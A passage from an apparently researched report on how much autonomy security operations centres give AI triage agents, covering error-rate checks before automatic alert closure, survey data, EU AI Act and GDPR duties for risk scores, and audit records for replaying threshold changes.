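Automatic dismissal of false positives begins at Levels 2 and 3. Analysts are still supposed to check the dismissed alerts, but the framework doesn't specify how many.

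Mohsin and colleagues calculate the appropriate autonomy A from the task's complexity C, its risk R and the analysts' trust T, each between 0 and 1:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much complexity and risk count. With both at 0.5, a simple but risky task (C = 0.3, R = 0.8) and moderate trust (T = 0.5) give A = 0.725, which is Level 3. If trust is complete (T = 1), A is 1 however risky the task is. Trust depends partly on the quality of the tool's explanations, so a vendor could raise the recommended autonomy by improving them without making the verdicts more accurate.

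Their case study has a similar weakness. An assistant called CyberAlly supported the defenders in simulated attacks on a port, and analysts gave it more autonomy as they came to trust it. The researchers report that false positives fell from 70% to 35% and investigation time fell from three hours to one. Neither figure shows how often CyberAlly dismissed a real attack, which a SOC needs to know before it allows automatic closure.

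Measured error rates are a safer basis for moving an alert type up a level. At the running example's costs, about 600 hidden-verdict checks of that type with no confirmed miss would justify automatic closure. The agent should also catch simulated attacks of that type, including some that are new to it. It should close an alert because of something it found, such as an approved change request, not because a search found nothing. The SOC should keep closed alerts so that it can reopen them.

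The number of checks matters more than the length of the trial. In an interview with PCQuest, Aaron Bugal of the security vendor Sophos calls the first 90 to 180 days especially important for reviewing an autonomous system's decisions. An alert type that occurs five times a week would produce only about 130 cases in 180 days. For a domain controller, where a missed attack costs $50,000, the SOC would need about 15,000 clean checks, so in practice people should keep reviewing those alerts.

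Returning an alert type to full human review should take much less evidence than removing that review. One confirmed miss in 600 checks raises the upper bound on the miss rate from about 1 in 170 to 1 in 105, which is enough to restore full review until the SOC has checked more cases. Full review should also resume immediately when the model changes or a log source fails, because the earlier checks no longer apply to the agent in use.

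### What SOCs allow in late 2026

Surveys disagree about how many SOCs use AI, mainly because their questions differ. Three of the four surveys in the table below come from vendors that sell AI for security operations: Crogl, which commissioned its survey from the Ponemon Institute (reported by TechSpective); Prophet Security (Kohgadai, 2026, *State of AI in the SOC 2026*); and Dropzone AI (ITPro, *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*). The fourth, Crowley's SANS survey, has vendor sponsors.

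| Survey | Vendor survey? | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANS | No, but sponsored | Respondents who use any AI or machine-learning tool | 79% |
| SANS | No, but sponsored | Respondents with AI in a defined workflow | 36% |
| Ponemon Institute for Crogl | Yes | Organisations with a SOC that have deployed AI in it | 57% |
| Prophet Security | Yes | Respondents who run AI in their SOC | 40% |
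| Dropzone AI | Yes | Respondents with AI in full production | 39% |

None of the AI users in Prophet Security's survey allow AI full autonomy. Among them, 57% require a person to review every verdict before an alert is closed, and 40% have senior analysts check a sample (respondents could choose more than one answer). If reviewers can see the AI's verdict, as they usually can, reviewing every alert is the cheapest policy only within a narrow range of error rates. Nineteen percent of these users rely on the vendor's accuracy figures, which may not apply to their own alerts.

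Darktrace's *Cybersecurity Operations*, another vendor survey, found that 74% of security professionals are limiting AI's autonomy in the SOC until explanations improve, although 89% say they already have good visibility into its reasoning. Better explanations would not show them how many attacks the tool misses.

Some providers already go much further. Bugal told PCQuest that autonomous functions review and close more than half of the cases in Sophos's managed service, which has more than 60,000 customers, but he gave no error rate.

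Customers are modestly satisfied with AI so far. The SOC-CMM 2026 Maturity Report surveyed about 200 SOCs in early 2026, as reported by The Hacker News (2026). About 10% said AI had delivered excellent value and 19% said good value, while the other 71% reported some value or none.

### The case for closing more alerts, and the case against

Supporters of automatic closure argue that a backlog of unread alerts is the larger danger, because an alert that nobody opens is also closed without a person, and no one has judged it. In its summary of Fuchs's paper, the SANS Institute asks whether SOCs that refuse AI assistance can survive. In Prophet Security's survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to matter. Forty percent had turned off, or said they might turn off, a detection rule because they lacked the staff to investigate its alerts.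 Vendors have an obvious interest in these figures, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

A SOC should start by using an agent on the alerts its analysts have no time to read. In the running example, 300 alerts a day score between 0.01 and 0.05 and go unread, and six of them are attacks. Even an agent that missed 40% of attacks would find three or four of the six. Using the agent on these alerts can only add to the attacks caught, provided that its false alarms don't take analysts away from more useful work. If the agent instead closed alerts that analysts now read, it could let through attacks that they would have caught.

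Being short of staff also changes the earlier cost comparison. A ten-minute investigation effectively costs the overstretched example team $100, so automatic closure is the cheapest option if fewer than about 1 in 34 "harmless" verdicts are wrong. An agent that gets 1 in 37 wrong would just qualify, but its error rate would be far too high for a team with time to spare.

The main objection to automatic closure is that its mistakes are likely to go unnoticed. An analyst who wrongly closes an alert leaves a record that a colleague might question, but nobody looks at a case the agent has closed unless the SOC samples those cases. Crowley writes of AI that performs badly: "The risk is that no one will know when it does." Threat hunting offers some protection, and 38% of Prophet Security's respondents said a hunt had found malicious activity that their detection tools had missed. A SOC that spends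 the time it saves on hunting will find more of this activity, but hunting doesn't measure how much remains undetected.

Critics also worry that analysts will lose the skills they need to challenge the agent. Cristian-Mihai Vidu, a SANS instructor quoted in Crowley's report, says AI builds on core investigative skills and doesn't replace them. New analysts traditionally learn those skills on routine alerts, which an agent would close first. None of these surveys measures whether skills decline, and seeing fewer routine alerts could help in some ways, since people in the experiment by Dutt and colleagues did worse after practising on mostly harmless alarms. But analysts who never see routine activity may not learn what is normal in their own organisation. A SOC could give new staff some of the hidden-verdict checks as practice, with an experienced analyst judging the same alerts separately.

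## Legal requirements and the records that meet them

A SOC has few legal duties concerning the scores it gives to files and machines, but it has more when it scores a person, such as an employee whose downloads look suspicious or a customer whose account the system locks. EU law has the most detailed rules on such scores. An organisation can usually meet them only if it can show afterwards what the tool did, who made the decision and why.

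### When a security tool is "high-risk"

Most duties in the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products covered by Annex I, or if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. Two of these listed uses matter to a SOC. Point 2 covers safety components in critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply. Point 4 covers employment, including systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour.

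Ordinary alert scoring falls outside point 2, because recital 55 of the Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples of these components, including tools that help to detect unauthorised access or suspicious email addresses. If a water company's tool spots strange commands to the pumps and stops them before they cause damage, it also has a safety function, so it is not intended solely for cybersecurity. It could be high-risk, but only if a member state has identified the company as a critical entity.

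Recital 55 deals with critical infrastructure and gives no exemption from point 4. This matters for insider-risk tools, which score employees on how likely they are to steal data or misuse their access. The European Commission counts "employee risk profiling" as an example of evaluating behaviour, which describes these tools closely. But it also exempts systems that employers use "purely and exclusively" for safety or to protect property and company assets. The two passages are compatible if classification depends on what the score is for:

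| Use of the score | Probable status under point 4 |
|---|---|
| Ranks alerts about laptops, with no total for each employee | Not high-risk |
| Ranks employees, but only the SOC sees it and uses it only to stop data theft | Not high-risk (asset protection) |
| Warns only the employee, who is about to send a file to the wrong person | Not high-risk |
| Goes to line managers or into appraisals | High-risk |
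| Regularly starts disciplinary cases | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because stopping theft protects company assets, but point 4 also covers decisions to end someone's employment. An employer that wants to rely on the exemption should give its human resources (HR) department evidence of what the employee did, such as a list of copied files, and keep the score inside the SOC.

Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people, as insider-risk scoring does. Splitting the scoring and the HR decision between two products does not help either, because the European Commission would assess the combination as one system.

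The vendor defines a tool's intended purpose. An employer that turns an ordinary security tool into a staff-evaluation tool can become its legal "provider" under Article 25 and take on the duties of a manufacturer. The vendor must then help the employer comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations, and access for testing. As under the original Act, a vendor that has clearly ruled out high-risk use does not have to provide this help.

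The guidelines are a non-binding draft. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 23 July 2026 and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Courts could also read point 4 differently.

The Annex I route mainly concerns manufacturers. Under the draft guidance, cybersecurity AI may fall within this route, for example when it is part of a regulated product (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2026). The Omnibus has since narrowed the route by excluding products that need outside certification only for reasons unrelated to health and safety.

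The EU AI Act has banned emotion recognition in the workplace since February 2025, with limited exceptions (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). An insider-risk tool that infers anger at an employer from employees' voices would probably break that rule.

### What the AI Act requires of a high-risk tool

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes and monitor the system in use. The Act doesn't list the fields that an insider-risk tool should log, so the provider and the employer have to decide which ones to include.

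Under Article 13, the provider must make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must cover accuracy, known limitations, human oversight and how to read the logs. For risk scores, they should explain whether a score such as 0.34 is a probability, which alerts the scoring was tested on and when it tends to fail.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Awareness may not be enough, since Bono's analysts missed many of the planted attacks even though they knew the agent's error rates. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is better evidence of effective oversight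 than a signed training form.

Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law requires something different
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work
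- tell people when the system makes decisions about them or helps to make them.

Article 86(1), which Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* reproduces, gives affected people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system from Annex III. Critical infrastructure systems are excluded. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employee could use this right even if a manager made the final decision.

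BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation, argues that the explanation should include the specific data used and how it led to the outcome. The article does not go into that much detail, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

The Omnibus delayed much of this:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans, and AI literacy (in a weaker form since July 2026) | 2 February 2025 |
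| Most other rules, including Article 86 by its wording | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 12 to 14 and 26, for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |

Under the Act, the AI literacy rule covers every SOC that uses AI, whether or not its tools are high-risk. The SOC must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but it doesn't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

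It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, but the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part. The Act also exempts existing high-risk systems until their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If an employee asked for an Article 86 explanation today, an employer could argue that the classification rule has been postponed or that its existing system is exempt.

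An employer with an older tool also needs to know what counts as a significant design change. Moving a threshold probably doesn't count, but replacing a points system with a language-model agent probably does. Technical standards offer little help so far. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had been published, and it covers providers' quality management.

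### When a score counts as an automated decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such a decision is allowed if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The organisation must then provide safeguards. For decisions based on a contract or consent, these include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the outcome. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so organisations should check the text in force.

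In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored someone whose loan application was then refused. It disclosed the score and explained its method in general terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could be unable to get an explanation of their score, because the agency would not owe one and the lender might not know how the score was calculated.

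In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case (C-203/22), decided in 2025, a mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

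### A locked account and a flagged employee

Suppose a company's system locks any account when a sign-in scores above 0.40. The sign-in from a new country and a new device, with impossible travel, scores 0.475, so the system locks the account without a human decision. Whether Article 22 applies depends on how the lock affects the person. An employee who rings the help desk and is working again after 20 minutes has probably not been significantly affected, but a customer who can't reach their savings for a week may well have been. The European Commission's draft AI Act guidelines similarly treat long or frequent suspensions from a work platform as potentially equivalent to dismissal.

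Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply to an account lock that the company calls a security measure. Recital 71 mentions the security and reliability of a service only as a purpose for which a law may authorise automated decisions. The company should therefore have a person review each lock quickly and give the account holder a way to respond.

If the customer asks for an explanation, the company could write:

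*We locked your account because someone signed in from a new country on a new device, too soon after your last sign-in for you to have travelled there. If the device had been one you had used before, the score would have been 0.25 and we would not have locked the account.*

The second sentence comes from removing the 1.0 points for a new device, which lowers the log-odds from −0.1 to −1.1. With a black-box model, the company would have to run the model again without that signal. Attackers could learn from such explanations, so the company may want to withhold some details. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling suggests that the company can't refuse every explanation for that reason, and that an authority or court may have to decide whether sensitive details must be disclosed.

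Suppose the SOC flags an employee as a risk and sends the score to HR, which then suspends the person. If the SOC and HR belong to the same employer, the question is whether HR made a real decision. If an outside security company produces the score, the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment might apply to that company too. But SCHUFA ran its own scoring business, and a contractor that only follows the employer's instructions is in a different legal position.

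Suppose HR suspended 38 of the 40 employees that the tool flagged. That looks like the "almost all cases" in SCHUFA, but HR might have investigated all 40 and found good reasons for 38 suspensions. The agreement rate can't show which happened, for the same reason it can't show whether an analyst relies on a tool appropriately. The employer needs records of what evidence HR examined, whether it had the authority to disagree, and why it decided as it did.

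### Rules that mention alert thresholds

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, Regulation 2022/2554) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. Article 10 requires them to define alert thresholds and criteria that trigger their response to incidents. They must also test their detection regularly and have enough resources to monitor user activity, anomalies and attacks.

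DORA doesn't prescribe threshold values. If the SOC in the running example belonged to a bank, its threshold of 0.05 would meet the duty to define one. It would be harder to show that ten analysts are enough. By its own calculation, the bank would be losing $6,000 a day because they can't investigate everything above 0.01, and a supervisor could reasonably ask why it accepted that loss.

Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 sets detailed rules under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive. It covers cloud, data-centre and managed security companies, among others, so it applies to many outsourced SOCs. Its annex requires these companies to set alarm thresholds where appropriate, respond to alarms in good time, and protect logs from unauthorised changes. They must also monitor in a way that minimises false positives and false negatives.

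No threshold can minimise false positives and false negatives at once, so the SOC has to choose a balance. The cost rule gives it a documented reason for that choice, which is more useful to a supervisor than a claim that both errors are as low as possible.

The general principles of US banking guidance apply to a risk score, although the guidance does not mention alert thresholds. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. It defines a model broadly as a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates. It recommends independent validation, continued monitoring, and documentation clear enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works and what its limits are. It also treats frequent overrides as a sign that the model may need revision. US regulators have since revisited this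 guidance, so a bank should check which version its supervisor applies and whether it covers generative AI.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a preliminary draft of its *Cyber AI Profile* in December 2025. The profile extends NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. A SOC can use it as a checklist, but it isn't a legal requirement.

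### Does any rule require a readable model?

These rules require records, oversight and information that people can use, but none of them requires a model that is interpretable by design. A SOC can provide all of these for a black-box model if it saves the inputs and can run the model again.

Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a person is entitled to know the principles "actually applied", so the faithfulness of an explanation is legally relevant. A SHAP chart or a language model's written reasons may include true facts that did not determine the score. The Court has not yet ruled on such methods, so an organisation that relies on them risks giving an explanation it can't defend.

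A points system is therefore safer for scores that can lock customers out or flag employees, because the organisation may owe those people individual explanations. There is much less legal reason to prefer one for scoring files and network traffic, although analysts may still find it easier to check.

### The alert record

The record that an analyst completes at closure already includes the score, the threshold, the evidence and the decision. An auditor also needs the exact input and the explanation as the analyst saw it. For the VPN sign-in, the full record might look like this:

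| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | New country: yes. New device: yes. Impossible travel: yes |
| Versions | Points model 2.3, score repair of 1 September, exception list 41 |
| Score and threshold | 0.475, with investigation from 0.05 |
| Explanation shown | Saved copy of the screen, with the points for each signal |
| First judgement | "Can't tell yet", before the score appeared |
| Decision | Wrong detection, closed by analyst 4 after six minutes |
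| Reason | Both location signals came from the company VPN; link to the address list |
| Corrected score | 0.03, without the two location signals |
| Effect on the employee | None; the account stayed open |

The input should contain the values the model received, not just a link to the original logs. "New country" depends on where the employee had signed in before that morning. If an auditor recalculated that value a month later, the country would no longer be new and the score would be different.

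A language model's verdict may be impossible to reproduce, because the model may answer the same request differently each time and its vendor may withdraw the version used. The SOC should therefore save the full request, the answer, the model version and the result of every search the agent made, so that an auditor can still check the evidence.

Alerts below the threshold need only a short record with the input values, score, threshold and versions. Without these, an auditor can't tell which alerts an analyst would have seen under a different threshold.

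### The threshold-change record

In the rollout example, the team exempts the installer's 120 alerts a day instead of raising the threshold. An exception also changes which alerts reach analysts, so it needs the same record as a moved threshold. Suppose the rollout runs on working days from 5 to 16 October 2026:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Exempt the installer's alerts; keep the threshold at 0.05 |
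| Conditions | This detection rule, the installer's digital signature, the company's deployment server, and laptops on that day's installation list |
| Evidence | Alerts scoring 0.05 to 0.2 rose from 120 a day to 240. In two days, analysts checked 120 installer alerts (no attacks) and 120 others (12 attacks). IT confirmed the rollout |
| Expected effect | Queue falls from 420 alerts a day to 300; attacks caught stay at 92 a day |
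| Alternative rejected | Threshold of 0.2: 180 alerts a day, 80 attacks caught |
| Requested by | Detection engineer |
| Approved by | SOC manager, 7 October |
| In force | 8 October, expiring automatically at 18:00 on 16 October |
| Checks | Analysts investigate a random tenth of exempted alerts, about 12 a day |
| Rollback | Remove the exception after one confirmed attack or more than 130 exempted alerts in a day; restore list 41 and review everything already exempted |
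| Backlog | 360 unread alerts from 5 to 7 October; remove the installer's and read the other 180 or so |

The rejected alternative shows the approver what the change was compared with. If an attack gets through later, a reviewer can also use it to judge whether the team made a reasonable choice with the information it had. The backlog is easy to forget because the new exception applies only to the following days. Reading its 180 alerts would take 30 hours and probably uncover about 18 attacks.

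The approver should know that, with no attacks found in 120 checks, up to about 2.5% of the installer's alerts could still be malicious. The random checks would add 84 more by 16 October, but even if they also find no attacks, that limit would fall only to about 1.5%. The approver is therefore relying mainly on IT's confirmation and on the narrow conditions.

### How an auditor replays the change

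To replay the change, an auditor runs the saved inputs through the saved settings and compares the result with what happened. For 8 October, the auditor would:

1. load the model, score repair, threshold and exception from the approved record
2. score all 10,120 alerts again and compare the results with the logged scores
3. apply the threshold and the exception, and compare the resulting queue with the real one
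4. repeat the calculation without the exception, and again with a threshold of 0.2
5. read a sample of closed alerts to check that the evidence supports the recorded reasons.

Suppose every score matches, but the replay puts 303 alerts in the queue and the log shows only 300. The three missing alerts came from laptops that were not on that day's installation list. The engineer had left the list condition out of the live rule, so the exception was broader than the manager had approved. The three alerts may be harmless, but analysts need to investigate them and the engineer needs to correct the rule.

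The fourth step tests the expected effect. Without the exception the queue should be about 420 alerts, and with a threshold of 0.2 it should be about 180. If the replay produced 250 at 0.2, the manager would have rejected that option because of a wrong figure.

Whether the exception lets attacks through is harder to verify. The team should catch about 460 attacks in five days, at 92 a day, but chance alone could put the total between roughly 420 and 500. The real range is wider, because one intrusion can cause many alerts. A total of 440 would not show that the exception had let attacks through.

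For the fifth step, 60 closed alerts are a reasonable start. If the evidence supports the reason in all 60, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the records have an unsupported reason. The auditor should choose the alerts at random and judge them before reading the analyst's decision, because an existing verdict can sway auditors too.

A replay shows whether the SOC followed its own settings. The SOC also needs audit samples, because a replay can't show whether the alerts below the threshold were harmless.

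### Keeping enough data, but not too much

A replay needs detailed records, but the GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The GDPR recognises security as a reason for processing personal data, but only as far as the processing is necessary and proportionate. A complete log of employees' sign-ins, downloads and risk scores is also a surveillance record and a valuable target for an attacker.

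At 10,000 alerts a day, six months of logs contain about 1.8 million records. Analysts investigate only about 55,000 of these, or 3%, so the SOC can keep much less about the rest:

| Alerts | What to keep | Suggested period |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Input values, score, versions and a code instead of a name | Six months |
| Investigated and closed | The full alert record, with links to evidence | One year |
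| Part of a confirmed attack | The full record and the original evidence | Until the case and any legal claims end |

These periods are a starting point, not legal limits. Six months matches the AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems. Thirty days would often be too short because investigations can take longer. The SOC should record its reason for each period, because a data-protection authority won't accept that the data might be useful one day.

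Most replays work without names, because the points model uses whether a device is new, not who owns it. The SOC can therefore replace names with codes and keep the list that links them in a separate system. The records are still personal data, because someone with the list can identify the people in them. Access to the list should require a reason and be logged. HR shouldn't have general access to the scores, both for privacy and because using them to evaluate staff could make the tool high-risk.

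Deleting personal data can conflict with protecting logs against tampering. In some logs, each entry includes a checksum of the previous one, so nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. If someone deletes an employee's data from such a log, the later checksums no longer match. The SOC can avoid this by storing personal data separately, encrypting each record with its own key, and calculating the checksums from the encrypted version. Destroying the key then makes the data unreadable without affecting the checksums.

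Nobody can replay those alerts once the data is gone, so the SOC should run its replays every quarter, before the six months are up, and keep the results: the settings tested, the number of alerts, the mismatches and how the team resolved them. The SOC can keep these results for years because they don't need to identify anyone.
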